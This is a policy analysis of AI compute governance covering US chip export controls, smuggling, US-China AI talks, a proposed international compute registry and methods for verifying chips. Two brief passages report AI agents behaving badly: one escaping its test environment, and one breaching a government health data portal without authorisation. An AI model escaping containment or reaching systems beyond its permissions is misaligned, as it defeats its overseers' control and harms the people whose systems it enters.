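The rule also requires a licence for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, because BIS considers the risk of diversion there higher than normal. American companies operating in those five countries are exempt if the exporter files reports. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) adds that the United Arab Emirates faces a new licence requirement, with an exception for approved organisations. Singapore and the Emirates were not exempted even though they belong to the American coalition and signed the San Francisco Declaration on secure AI supply chains on 15 November, the same day BIS (2026) announced the rule.

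"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance (TPP). A chip's TPP is its peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, times the number of bits in each number it works with. An H100 performs about 990 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, which gives it a TPP of 15,832. The threshold is therefore 12,000,000 ÷ 15,832, or roughly 750 H100s. At 40% utilisation, a cluster of that size would need about a year to reach 10^25 FLOP:

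750 × 10^15 × 0.4 = 3 × 10^17 FLOP per second

10^25 ÷ (3 × 10^17) = 3.3 × 10^7 seconds, or 386 days

A training run of 10^26 FLOP would take more than ten years with 16-bit numbers and might take half as long with 8-bit numbers. The threshold is low enough to catch any data centre that could train a frontier model for a Chinese customer in a useful time, as long as the operator and its supplier identify the customer correctly.

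The hypothetical Canadian cluster of 25,000 H100s is at 33 times the threshold. The Canadian company now needs permission from the US government to rent it to a Chinese developer for 12 days. Under the ICGC, it would only have to report the customer.

The customer checks also resemble the ICGC's. A company selling chips must find out whom the data centre serves and who owns those customers, and be able to show BIS the results. National Law Review explains that if a data centre refuses to provide the information, the law presumes that the seller knows of a prohibited use unless the seller can resolve the doubt. In effect, the United States is building part of an international system of identity checks by itself. Other governments have no say in it and no right to see the information.

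### How far the rule can reach

BIS may face a challenge to its legal authority over rented compute. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that BIS used to tell companies that its regulations did not cover providing computational capacity, because the provider ships nothing to the user. BIS had also supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill that would have given it this authority. It now says its 2023 rule already covered some rented compute. A company that relied on the older advice would have a reason to contest this.

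The rule applies only to exports, so it does not cover chips installed in data centres inside the United States. National Law Review concludes that it also does not cover computing power that a Chinese company rents from an American site. Other laws may cover such rentals.

Enforcing a country's export controls abroad depends on governments that did not write them. Singapore says it does not implement unilateral export controls imposed by foreign jurisdictions, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's Jensen Huang officially called to Congress*. BIS says it may impose import restrictions or new licence requirements on countries that tolerate evasion. Mondaq's *Navigating GPU Export Controls And AI Use Restrictions In Data Center Operations* (2026) describes a bill in Congress, the MATCH Act, that would use similar pressure to make allies match American controls on chipmaking equipment.

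Some governments may cooperate for their own reasons. Malaysia's trade minister said in November that data centres there would have to disclose their chip imports and power use, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). This would give Malaysia part of a national compute registry before any international body asked for one.

The Megaspeed case shows how slow enforcement can be. American authorities opened an investigation in 2024 and asked Nvidia for records in May 2025, and Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed the next month. It was November 2026 before the Commerce Department put Megaspeed and six other companies on its Entity List, which means the department will normally refuse licences for sales to them, according to Qazinform's *U.S. blacklists Nvidia-linked Megaspeed* (2026). A 10^26 FLOP training run on a tenth of the estimated smuggled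 stock would take about two months, so penalties this slow can deter later smuggling but come too late to stop such a run.

### Chinese substitutes

American enforcement can do least to block the supply of Chinese-designed chips, but low production makes them a poor replacement for Western chips for now. Epoch AI forecasts that Huawei will produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026. Its *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* attributes the shortfall partly to controls on chipmaking equipment, which make mass production more expensive. The software for Chinese chips is also unstable and poorly documented compared with Nvidia's. Epoch AI therefore expects Chinese developers to prefer Western chips for at least the next few years, although they can train on Chinese ones at a higher cost.

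Some of these substitutes relied on foreign manufacturing. Huawei allegedly obtained more than two million chips made in Taiwan, according to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*. The November rule makes it harder for Chinese designers to use foreign factories, which should leave them more dependent on China's own production.

Not all of this substitution results from the controls. The United States lifted its ban on the H20, a less powerful chip Nvidia designed for China, in July 2025, and China then restricted imports of it. Tang and Tran (2026), in *A Changing Export Control Landscape*, likewise find that the American decision to sell the more powerful H200 to China does not seem to have changed China's drive to make its own chips. If the Chinese government wants an independent supply whatever Washington does, loosening the controls would give China more compute now without keeping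 it dependent on American chips later.

### Whether the controls slowed China

Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) argues that export controls alone will largely fail to slow Chinese AI, both because of smuggling and because the policy treats hardware as the key to AI capability, an assumption that advances in the technology have made outdated.

This argument has some support, because the United States' large lead in compute seems to produce a much smaller lead in models. The United States has about seven times as much AI compute as China. If the two countries' leading training runs differed in the same proportion, and the compute for such runs doubled every six months, China would be about 17 months behind. But Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that if the United States paused AI development, the nearest Chinese company could catch up in around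 six months. Chinese developers may be concentrating their compute on fewer projects, or copying American methods and outputs.

The six-month estimate is more than a year old, and more recent evidence on models is mixed in quality. El Español presents the Chinese model Kimi K3 as a challenge to American dominance, notable for its efficiency and programming ability, but this is a journalist's impression and does not measure the gap.

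There is better evidence that the controls restrict the supply of compute. Smuggled chips can cost 1.5 to 2 times the manufacturer's price, according to Epoch AI, so a fixed budget buys a third to a half fewer chips. Buyers would not pay that premium if they could easily get equivalent chips legally. Tang and Tran also expect H200 sales to relieve a compute shortage that holds back frontier training by Chinese companies.

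This effect persists despite smuggling. Suppose smuggled chips made up a third of China's compute and enforcement had removed them all. If the remaining stock doubled every six months, China would return to its previous level in about three and a half months. By this rough estimate, smuggling has shortened the United States' lead by a few months. The reduction could be much larger if the true smuggled total is near the top of Epoch AI's range.

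A national control can also weaken because the government that made it changes its mind. US licences could have let more chips into China than smuggling did. By May 2026, the Commerce Department had approved the sale of nearly 880,000 chips to China, almost twice Epoch AI's median estimate for two years of smuggling, although none of the approved chips had shipped by then. The rule that allowed such sales, published in the Federal Register, caps shipments of each product to China and Macau at half the volume sold for use in the United States, which is a generous limit for a chip that sells well at home.

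China still has enough compute to train large models, but US export controls make that compute scarcer and more expensive. How much the controls have slowed China is uncertain, because nobody can observe how many chips it would have bought without them. American companies were also already ahead in 2022, and China's own import restrictions have since reduced its supply.

### Denying chips and restraining training

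Export controls are meant to keep compute from rivals, and BIS says it wants to prevent foreign adversaries from using it for purposes such as weapons development, cyber-espionage and disinformation. The controls do not restrain dangerous training by American developers, who can rent the Canadian cluster or an American data centre for a run of any size without triggering the new rule. Denying chips to China could not have prevented OpenAI's agents from escaping their test environment in 2026, because the developer and its systems were American.

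Whether a given amount of smuggling means the controls have failed also depends on which of the two aims they serve. A government that wants to stay ahead of a rival can accept some smuggling, because the rival may still be well behind even if smuggled chips increase its compute by half. A government that fears a catastrophe from a single training run can accept much less, because a small part of the estimated smuggled stock is enough for a run of 10^26 FLOP.

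Export controls also provide no evidence on whether American developers would move abroad to avoid strict rules at home, but they do offer a model for discouraging it. American law already applies licence requirements to the subsidiaries of Chinese companies wherever they are, and Congress could write a law on AI training that applied to American companies in the same way. Foreign developers would still be free to continue, and an international agreement is meant to close that gap.

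However, the controls could make such an agreement harder to keep. If China joined the ICGC, Chinese owners would have to report their large clusters, including any that contain smuggled chips. Buying those chips breaks no Chinese law, but an honest report would show American investigators where the chips had ended up. China would have a reason to under-report unless the United States promised not to use the registry to enforce its export controls.

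## Whether China would take part, and on what terms

Unlike the Trump administration, the Chinese government supports international rules for AI. It has proposed them repeatedly since 2025 and has founded an organisation to develop them. Its main proposals would spread AI to more countries and keep it under human control, but would not limit how much compute anyone may use for training. China and the United States have agreed in writing only to hold talks on AI and set up a channel for reporting incidents.

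### China's stated position

China set out its approach in the Global AI Governance Action Plan, which Premier Li Qiang presented in Shanghai in July 2025. The plan calls on countries to build computing power, data centres and clean energy faster, and to help developing countries do the same. It also calls for common technical standards for computing power. On safety, it proposes risk assessments, testing, rules graded by risk and the sharing of information about threats, with the UN in the leading role.

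Like the ICGC proposal by Behrens and colleagues, the Chinese plan calls for common standards, impact assessments and attention to places with little compute. But Behrens and colleagues wanted thresholds to identify high-risk training, whereas the Chinese plan treats compute as infrastructure that the world needs more of.

In June 2026 China's State Council Information Office published a white paper on global governance that criticised trade wars and emphasised support for developing economies. Quartz reports that at its release, Foreign Minister Wang Yi called for a global AI cooperation organisation open to any country. Zhao Haibing, the vice chair of China's top economic agency, criticised "closed, exclusive and monopolistic approaches to tech development". The alternatives he offered were a UN-led framework, a programme to build AI skills and capacity in other countries, and AI partnerships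 within BRICS and the Shanghai Cooperation Organisation, both of which include China. On the same day, the G7 met in Évian, without China, to discuss trusted partners' access to American models.

China also argues that AI safety should not become a pretext for technological barriers, according to The Straits Times' *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks*. A registry that only records clusters would not create such a barrier, but a compute threshold would if crossing it led other countries to withhold chips. Belfield's proposal to sell advanced chips only to countries with approved safeguards would also create one. Beijing already regards many American technology controls as attempts to preserve American dominance.

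Chinese officials who call for restraint mostly mean restraint in how people use AI. In November 2024, Presidents Xi and Biden agreed that humans should keep control over decisions to use nuclear weapons. In June 2026, China's disarmament ambassador, Shen Jian, told a UN meeting that weapons should remain under human control. A government can keep both promises while training models of any size. A ceiling on compute would make it harder for China to meet the goal in its latest five-year plan to "seize the commanding heights of science and technology development" (Lonergan 2026, *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*).

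China's silence about a cap on compute is weak evidence that it would refuse one. The United States is not offering a cap, and a government that might accept one in return for something else has little reason to say so in advance. China also has an office that could negotiate, because its Foreign Ministry has made AI a formal responsibility of the arms control department, which also handles nuclear weapons. In Washington, several agencies share responsibility for AI.

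Chinese commentators are suspicious of proposals to slow AI down. After Amodei called for a slower pace in September 2026, the state-run newspaper Global Times interviewed experts who saw the idea as a way to contain China. One of them, the telecom analyst Ma Jihua, said of American companies, "They all want others to slow down while they keep running" (Sputnik's *US AI Slow Down Tug-Of-War Designed to Contain China* (2026)). Such interviews are not official policy, but the suspicion has some basis, because Amodei's letter also called for tighter chip controls on China.

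Even US-Soviet nuclear coordination, the usual precedent for arms control, looks different from Beijing. In Townhall's *Trump Has the Cards for an AI Deal With China* (2026), Mark Beall recalls telling a Chinese counterpart that the two powers took more than a decade after the Cuban Missile Crisis to build toward that coordination. The counterpart replied, "That did not end well for the Soviet Union."

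### The organisation in Shanghai

China proposed the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in July 2025. At a summit in South Korea that autumn, Xi Jinping said the organization could set governance rules and make AI a "public good for the international community", according to Dawn's *China’s Xi pushes for global AI body at Apec summit*. Twenty-nine countries signed the founding agreement on 16 July 2026.

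*29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (Xinhua, 2026) names Russia, Kazakhstan, Pakistan, Indonesia and Laos among the signatories to the WAICO agreement. *World AI Cooperation Organization founded in Shanghai* (Stan, 2026) also lists Belarus, Serbia, Cuba, Brazil and Venezuela, and counts ten African and twelve Asian members. WAICO includes China, which has about 10% of the world's AI compute, but not the United States, which has 72%, or its G7 partners. Nvidia, TSMC and ASML are all based outside the member countries.

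Under the agreement, WAICO is an independent intergovernmental organisation meant to promote cooperation and global governance and to keep AI beneficial, safe and fair. Xinhua's summary of the agreement mentions no compute registry, threshold or inspections. Members could add such powers later, since Xi has said the organisation could set rules. But a compute cap adopted by WAICO would bind China and not American developers, so China has no obvious reason to propose one. The organisation is better placed to help its members obtain compute than to restrict it.

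WAICO is encouraging for the ICGC because it shows that China is willing to sign a treaty and host a permanent institution on AI. But now that China is a founder and the host of WAICO, it has less reason to join the ICGC, whose founders are all members of the G7.

### What Washington and Beijing have written down

Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May 2026, in Washington in September and in Shenzhen in November, and they plan to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December. Their governments' AI talks grew out of trade negotiations. According to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026), officials held the first AI dialogue in September as part of a regular round of economic and trade consultations.

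China and the United States published separate accounts of the Washington summit. China's says they agreed to establish a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with the next round in November, and a communication channel for AI-related incidents (Xinhua, *China, U.S. reach consensus on eight outcomes in Xi's visit*, 2026). The American fact sheet lists the same two items but calls the dialogue the "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" (The Korea Times, *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel*, 2026). The White House said the leaders had also agreed on the term "super intelligence". China's foreign ministry said only that it respects the American wording (Mint, *US-China AI hotline?*).

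A separate Chinese statement on the summit went a little further, saying that the two countries can "jointly prevent the misuse and abuse of AI" and that AI must stay under human control. Lonergan, who quotes the statement, points out that the dialogue and the channel have no means of enforcement or verification and would not restrain AI development in either country.

On 10 November Bessent said both sides expected to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to Head Topics' *Scott Bessent Previews US-China AI Dialogue Ahead of Shenzhen Talks* (2026). That would have brought the talks closer to the work of the safety institutes. But accounts of the Shenzhen summit, held nine days later, describe a conversation about AI between the presidents and mention no separate session of the dialogue.

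The best-known result of the Shenzhen meeting comes from a CNBC interview the next day, in which Bessent said the two presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made by AI, and that AI should not act autonomously in major military actions (The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). In the vaguer Chinese version, Xi told Trump that the two countries should work together to prevent AI security risks and ensure that AI "remains under human control", according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026).

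VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* points out that no written statement released after the talks contained the military agreement. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* reports that neither government has explained how the agreement would work or how anyone would monitor compliance. The two governments would first have to decide which operations count as major and how much human participation is enough.

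| Subject | Form of the commitment |
|---|---|
| Dialogue on AI risks and benefits (September) | In both governments' written accounts |
| Channel for AI incidents (September) | In both governments' written accounts |
| Memorandum on military crisis communication (September) | Promised in writing; the two militaries were still working on it in November |
| Humans involved in major military decisions (November) | Described by Bessent on television |
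| "Moderate regulations for safety purposes" (November) | Trump's remarks to a reporter |

In the last item in the table, Trump said that he and Xi both wanted such regulations and would work on them together, though not if they would destroy "trillions of dollars of value" (Frudd, 2026, *Bessent*). He had sounded less willing in September, when he said that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes" and that a country in the lead does not "open it up" (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*). The later remarks are the closest he has come to accepting common rules with China, but he did not say what the rules would cover.

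### Why China would reject second place

In *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (October 2026), Simon Goldstein and Peter Salib argued that China will not accept an agreement to pace AI development that would leave it permanently in second place. They concluded that the United States must be prepared to threaten "throttling", or holding back China's AI, to encourage a deal that binds both sides. American tools for throttling include limits on chips, chipmaking machines, rented compute and distillation.

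Whether an agreement fixes China in second place depends on what it limits. Freezing each country's total AI compute at today's level would leave the United States with 72% of the present world total and China with 10%, a ratio of about seven to one. If both countries cut their compute in half, the ratio would stay the same. If both accepted China's present level as a common ceiling, the United States would have to give up 86% of its compute. China would have good reason to refuse the freeze or the equal cuts, and the United States would have good reason to refuse the common ceiling.

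A limit on the size of a single training run would divide the losses differently. If the limit were 10^26 FLOP, both countries could reach it, since a cluster of 100,000 H100s can do that much computation in 29 days. China could then match the largest American training runs. The United States could still train more models, run more experiments and serve more users, and its extra experiments might produce better algorithms that put it ahead again.

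Scher and colleagues' draft agreement uses this kind of limit and gives both countries a veto, so it formally treats China as an equal. Washington might reject it for that reason. American companies would give up most of their lead in the largest models, and Trump has said he intends to keep that lead.

### What a threat could change

A simple calculation shows how throttling could help and where it would fail. Suppose that continuing the race is worth 5 to China under present restrictions, but only 3 if the United States throttles its AI. A deal that limits both countries equally is worth 4. With no threat, China refuses, because 5 is more than 4. Now suppose that China expects throttling with probability q if it refuses:

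value of refusing: 3 × q + 5 × (1 − q) = 5 − 2q

The deal is China's better choice when q is above 1/2. But if the deal fixed China in second place and were worth only 2, China would refuse it even if throttling were certain, because being throttled would still be worth 3. With these numbers, a threat can lead China to accept a mutual deal but not a lopsided one, which is consistent with both halves of Goldstein and Salib's argument.

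China must also believe that the throttling will stop if it agrees. If it expects American restrictions to continue anyway and reduce the value of the mutual deal from 4 to 2, it will again refuse. In November 2026 the United States tightened its controls on rented compute without offering to relax them in return for an AI agreement. Such a step makes later threats more believable but gives China no reason to expect relief.

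It is uncertain how much the United States could slow China. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese developers are six to seven months behind American ones, and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they could not follow them closely. Following closely includes distillation, adopting methods that American companies have already proved, and stealing secrets. The United States could stop only some of this, because researchers also learn from published work and from each other.

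Compute gives the United States more direct leverage. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* puts the American advantage at roughly 16 to 1, more than twice the ratio implied by Epoch AI's shares. Even at the lower ratio, China is short of chips. But Chinese companies have ordered few of the H200s they may now buy, which Bessent attributes to China's effort to build its own chip industry. Threatening to withhold H200s therefore gives the United States little leverage. Tighter limits on chipmaking machines would hurt China more, but would take longer to affect its chip supply.

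The United States may also hesitate to carry out the threat. China cut supplies of rare earths in 2025 in response to American tariffs, and could do so again. The two countries' trade truce lasts only until 10 January 2027, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. In early December Elbridge Colby, the Pentagon's top policy official, said the United States was "not pursuing the strangulation of China" and was open to "a deal of some kind" (The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026)). Colby was speaking about relations in general. His remarks may make Chinese officials more willing to bargain, but they also make severe throttling sound less likely.

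Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official now at the Council on Foreign Relations, said the limited results of the September summit may be close to the most that the US-China relationship can accommodate, VOA reports. The United States leads, but China is close enough to believe it can catch up, so it has little reason to accept limits while it is behind.

So far, events fit McGuire's view. Three summits in 2026 produced a dialogue and a plan for an incident channel, but no limits on AI development. However, they did not test Goldstein and Salib's idea, because the United States never offered to ease its controls in exchange for such limits. Goldstein and Salib agree with McGuire that the obstacle is China's belief that it can catch up by racing. Throttling is an attempt to change that belief. It could succeed, or it could convince Beijing that Washington's safety concerns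 were a cover for containment.

### Whether the United States wants a deal

*America First* suggests that Chinese developers would slow down along with American ones. If so, the United States may not need China's agreement. The ChinaTalk analysis reaches a similar conclusion, using the example of American companies holding each model back for an extra six months. If access to American models is worth about six months of progress to China, Chinese developers would lose about as much time as they gained from the delay.

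If that is correct, the United States could restrain its companies first and negotiate later, because China would gain too little from continuing alone to make this restraint pointless. But the analysis is about who leads, and a government worried about catastrophe also has to consider how capable Chinese models become in absolute terms.

Amodei has written that how far democracies can slow down "will be limited by the lead" that American companies have over China. Qian, in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, asked people in Washington how large a lead would be enough, and nobody had a clear answer. She argues that the fear of losing to China depends less on measurements than on perceived threats, so a larger lead may never feel sufficient. In September, Trump put the lead at one year or more, well above ChinaTalk's estimate, and still refused to slow down. An American government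 that always wants a larger lead would treat throttling China as a goal in itself and would not trade it away.

### Small steps first

Lonergan recommends judging the current talks as confidence-building measures, which are voluntary, non-binding steps that make rivals more transparent to each other and help them communicate. The United States and the Soviet Union used such measures during the Cold War. These measures can reduce the risk that one side mistakes an accident for an attack, and they do not require anyone to decide who will be first or second in AI.

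China has its own reasons to want international governance of AI computing power, whether or not it trusts the United States. In a 2021 position paper on military AI, it warned of "strategic miscalculation" and the escalation of conflicts. Lonergan notes that China also sees AI as a risk to the security of its regime and ruling party.

The incident channel is the most concrete step so far, but it is incomplete. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that each government would first need a domestic system requiring major AI companies to report serious incidents. The two governments would then have to agree on how serious an incident must be before one notifies the other, and would probably need technical staff. Berkowitz (2026) found it unclear what kinds of incidents would qualify (*U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*).

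Triolo's example of a likely trigger is an AI agent that gains unauthorised access to computers in either country. Australia has already reported such a case, saying that an OpenAI agent breached a government health data portal. Under a working channel, the developer would report the breach to its own government, which would alert the other country and explain that nobody had ordered it.

Slow replies from China would be a serious weakness in an AI crisis channel with the United States. Chinese officials refused to answer American calls about a suspected spy balloon in February 2023. Carla Freeman of Johns Hopkins University argues that Chinese officials will not communicate with the United States until the top leadership has settled on a response, which can take days or longer. An automated cyberattack could do its damage long before then, so the channel would help little unless lower-ranking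 staff could send and answer a first message on their own authority.

Two scholars in a long-running dialogue between Brookings and Tsinghua University have proposed ways to make the promises more precise. Melanie Sisson of Brookings proposes that only humans should decide whether to start an AI-enabled cyberattack on the other country's nuclear command systems or important infrastructure. Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University wants a common definition of "meaningful human control", so that the two governments cannot use the same words for different levels of autonomy. He also proposes a military hotline for AI incidents. Neither government has publicly endorsed these ideas.

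The two governments could take similar steps on compute. Once a year, each could tell the other how many clusters above an agreed size it has and their total capacity, without naming the users or their purposes. This would be a small part of the ICGC's registry and would reveal less than the full version, although China would still worry about exposing smuggled chips.

Measures like these mainly reduce the risk of misunderstanding. A developer could report every incident promptly and still train a more dangerous model the following month. The measures would contribute to an agreement on compute if officials used them to establish the reporting laws and technical offices that such an agreement would also need.

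### Where the two governments could meet

The G20, which Behrens and colleagues suggested as a way to reach countries outside the G7, includes the United States, China, India and Brazil. Britain takes over the G20 presidency in 2027. On 30 November 2026 Prime Minister Andy Burnham said Britain would use the presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" on AI, covering human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use.

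Much of the compact should be acceptable to Beijing. Xi himself has endorsed human control, and incident disclosure would extend what he agreed with Trump. Independent checks would be harder for Beijing to accept, since they could involve outsiders examining Chinese models. The compact's announced subjects do not include compute, but a requirement to report large clusters could fit under risk disclosure. The G20 has no permanent secretariat, so it could endorse a registry but would need another body to run it. It also works by consensus, so the United States could block the text.

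China's preferred forum is the UN. In August 2025 the General Assembly created a scientific panel of 40 independent experts and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance open to every member state. The panel summarises evidence and does not write rules. It could publish estimates of world compute, as the ICGC's registry would, but it could not require compute owners to report what they have. The United States voted against the panel's appointment in the General Assembly in February 2026.

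A bilateral agreement between the United States and China would cover most of the world's compute with only two parties. Epoch AI estimates that they hold about 82% of the total, and Quartz reports that Stanford University's AI Index puts their share at nine-tenths. Their presidents already meet regularly and have a dialogue to build on. Trump objects to "globalist" regulation but has said he is willing to work with Xi on moderate rules. A bilateral deal would not require him to accept an international secretariat.

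There is a precedent for opening an AI agreement between the United States and China to other countries. In 1967 the United States and the Soviet Union submitted identical drafts of the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) to a disarmament committee in Geneva, and other countries could sign the treaty the next year. But countries with little compute could object to an agreement written by the United States and China, just as states without nuclear weapons have long objected to the NPT.

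### Whether a G7 body could attract China

The G7 has founded international bodies before, with different outcomes for China. G7 leaders created the Financial Action Task Force in 1989 to fight money laundering, and China joined in 2007. G7 governments set up the Missile Technology Control Regime in 1987 to restrict exports of missiles and their parts. China applied to join in 2004, but the members have never admitted it.

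China joined the Financial Action Task Force, so a G7 origin does not rule out Chinese membership. It had a practical reason to join, because the task force's judgements affect how banks treat a country. But it joined 18 years after the G7 founded the task force, and by then others had written the basic rules. Existing members can also be the obstacle, as the Missile Technology Control Regime shows. If the ICGC admitted new members only by consensus, a single government that distrusted China could keep it out.

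The ICGC's design suits China's stated terms in several respects. Any country could join, all members would govern it together, it would study unequal access to compute, and it would impose no caps. But its founders would be G7 countries, which is harder to reconcile with China's objection to exclusive groups, especially if they chose the first thresholds before China joined.

China would also get little information in return for its own unless the United States joined. If every other country became a member, China would report on its 10% of the world's compute and receive reports on the other members' 18% or so. It would learn almost nothing about its main rival's clusters, apart from those that American companies run in other countries. American allies, meanwhile, could pass China's reports to the United States. The ICGC could reduce this imbalance by letting a member withhold its detailed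 reports until the other largest owners of compute had filed theirs. China could then help write the standards from the beginning and disclose its clusters only when the United States did.

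## Whether an agreement on compute could be checked and would still limit risk

If China and the United States each disclosed their clusters on condition that the other did too, each would still have to decide whether to believe the other's disclosure. Scher and Thiergart (2024) examine how each government could confirm that the other was keeping an agreement in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*. They assume that a cheating state would have plenty of money and skilled engineers. They conclude that verifying many kinds of agreement is probably feasible, but that most of the methods they describe need years of research first. Until then, inspectors with access to data centres could often be used instead.

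A verifier would have to establish how many AI chips exist, where they are, who holds them and what they compute. An error at one step carries through to the next. Even perfect monitoring of a declared data centre would not detect chips that the owner never declared.

### How many chips the factories make

New chips are the easiest to check because only a few factories can make them. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, propose tracking each chip from fabrication through testing and packaging to its installation in a monitored data centre. Inspectors could compare figures from different stages. If a packaging plant received enough high-bandwidth memory for 100,000 chips but reported making 90,000, it would have to explain the difference. They think this would work today because only three companies make the memory, a secret factory for frontier chips would be too large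 and complex to build, and governments could halt production in the worst case.

This step needs little new technology. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) rates 20 methods on a scale from deployable now to speculative. Physical inspections are deployable now, and a chip registry needs engineering work but no basic research. A rival who saw the factory records would learn how many chips each designer ordered and how many came out defective. These figures are valuable commercial secrets, but they contain no information about anyone's AI models.

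Existing chips are harder to count. Koopmanschap and Barten start from Epoch AI's total of 20.2 million frontier AI chips. Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of them to the company that owns them, and attributed 1.12 million to China and 3.36 million to a mixture of small companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that further work could trace many of these, leaving around a million chips unaccounted for. That is a rough upper limit on the size of the largest hidden cluster, and 40 times the size of the Canadian cluster in the earlier examples.

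Inspectors would also need to know who a factory was making chips for. Until November 2026, American rules let chip factories and packaging companies clear advanced chips for Chinese designers by certifying the orders themselves, according to ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead*. The new export rule ended that, but it gives nobody access to factories in China. An agreement would have to include inspections there, or the count would miss the chips China makes for itself.

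### Where the chips are

A verifier can track chips it already knows about or search for undeclared sites. Scher and Thiergart put more trust in tracking chips, because a secret data centre may be hard to find and several small data centres can increasingly work together as one large one.

The cheapest way to check where a chip is located is a ping check. A trusted server sends the chip a coded message, the chip replies using a secret key stored inside it, and the server times the reply. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond. If a server in Singapore gets the reply within two milliseconds, the chip is at most about 200 kilometres away, because the signal has to travel both ways, so it can't be in China. The owner can delay the reply, which makes the chip look farther away, but can't make it arrive early.

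Jacob Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen of CSET compared five kinds of location check: physical inspections, mail inspections, video inspections, inventory software and geolocation, which includes ping checks. They asked whether each method was verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. Feldgoise told Tavenner that only physical inspections and ping checks met all four criteria. The researchers then simulated more than 10 million scenarios to compare costs. Physical inspections did not find more diverted chips per dollar than ping checks in any of them. The researchers still recommend inspections as a supplement, especially for following up suspicious results.

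*Location Verification for AI Chips*, from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), had already found software-based checks feasible and relatively cheap. Ansari cites its estimate that setting up the system, with several dozen servers, and maintaining it for several years would cost less than $1 million. For comparison, $1 million would buy about 32 chips at the average price in the Supermicro smuggling case, about $31,000 each. Sending people to investigate chips that fail a check would cost extra.

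CSET puts the accuracy of ping checks at about 20 miles at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). That is usually enough for export controls, which depend on the country a chip is in. A treaty inspector would need to know whether a chip was in its declared building or a warehouse across town. A ping check can't show that, or who is using the chip.

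A state could defeat the location check by moving a chip's key to another device near the server. Tee and Happel, in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, suggest identifying each chip by small physical differences in its hardware instead. Their method recognised up to 100% of chips correctly, but only in small-scale tests.

Companies have begun to use location checks. Nvidia said on 30 November 2026 that it would require cloud companies outside the United States that specialise in renting out AI chips to use its free Fleet Intelligence tool (Martin, 2026, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*). The tool covers more than 100,000 chips, about 0.5% of the 20.2 million that Koopmanschap and Barten count worldwide. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* notes that Nvidia has disclosed no penalties for companies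 that refuse. The tool relies on signed reports, which work only on Nvidia's two newest generations of chip and so don't cover the H100.

The Chip Security Act, a bill in the US Congress, would require location checks or another security measure, such as "periodic" inspections, for exported chips. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, objects that periodic inspections need not be unannounced, so an owner who knew the date could move chips before the inspectors arrived. Rehman has no legal background, but the objection is sound and would apply equally to a treaty.

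Location checks reveal little to a rival. The Center for AI Safety, which supports the bill, points out that ping software would show a chip's approximate region, but not the models or data on it. However, according to TRT World's *Nvidia developing chip location tech to curb AI processor smuggling*, China's cybersecurity regulator has questioned Nvidia about whether such features could give the United States access to secure systems, which Nvidia denies. China is unlikely to accept Nvidia's version in a treaty because Nvidia runs the servers. It might accept a version whose code it could read and whose servers an international body ran.

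### Finding undeclared sites

The search for undeclared chips relies mostly on satellite images, electricity records and informants. A data centre with 10,000 H100s draws about 10 megawatts, and its cooling towers stand out because the building is small. In one sample, a program that classified satellite images found every data centre above 10 megawatts and missed all four below that size. Koopmanschap and Barten therefore think outsiders can find most sites with 10,000 H100s or more if the owners don't hide them. If an owner does try to hide a site, nobody can rule out one with between 10,000 and 100,000 H100s. This estimate rests mainly on one study of public data, and intelligence agencies may do better.

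The table combines their findings with the training-time formula, at 40% utilisation.

| Cluster | What outsiders can see | Time to 10^24 FLOP | Time to 10^25 FLOP | Time to 10^27 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 H100s | A very large site that is difficult to conceal | 7 hours | 3 days | 289 days |
| 10,000 H100s | Unusual cooling towers | 3 days | 29 days | 8 years |
| 1,000 H100s | Cooling like that of a hospital or hotel | 29 days | 289 days | 79 years |
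| 100 H100s | A 12-metre container | 289 days | 8 years | Centuries |

Whether a verifier can find every site capable of breaking the limit depends on how low the limit is. Four of the proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare ban training above a set amount of compute, two at 10^27 FLOP, one at 10^25 and one at 10^24. Breaking a 10^27 limit within a year would take nearly 80,000 H100s. A limit of 10^24, the one in Scher and colleagues' draft agreement, is far harder to enforce, because a site with 1,000 H100s could break it in a month and would probably go unnoticed.

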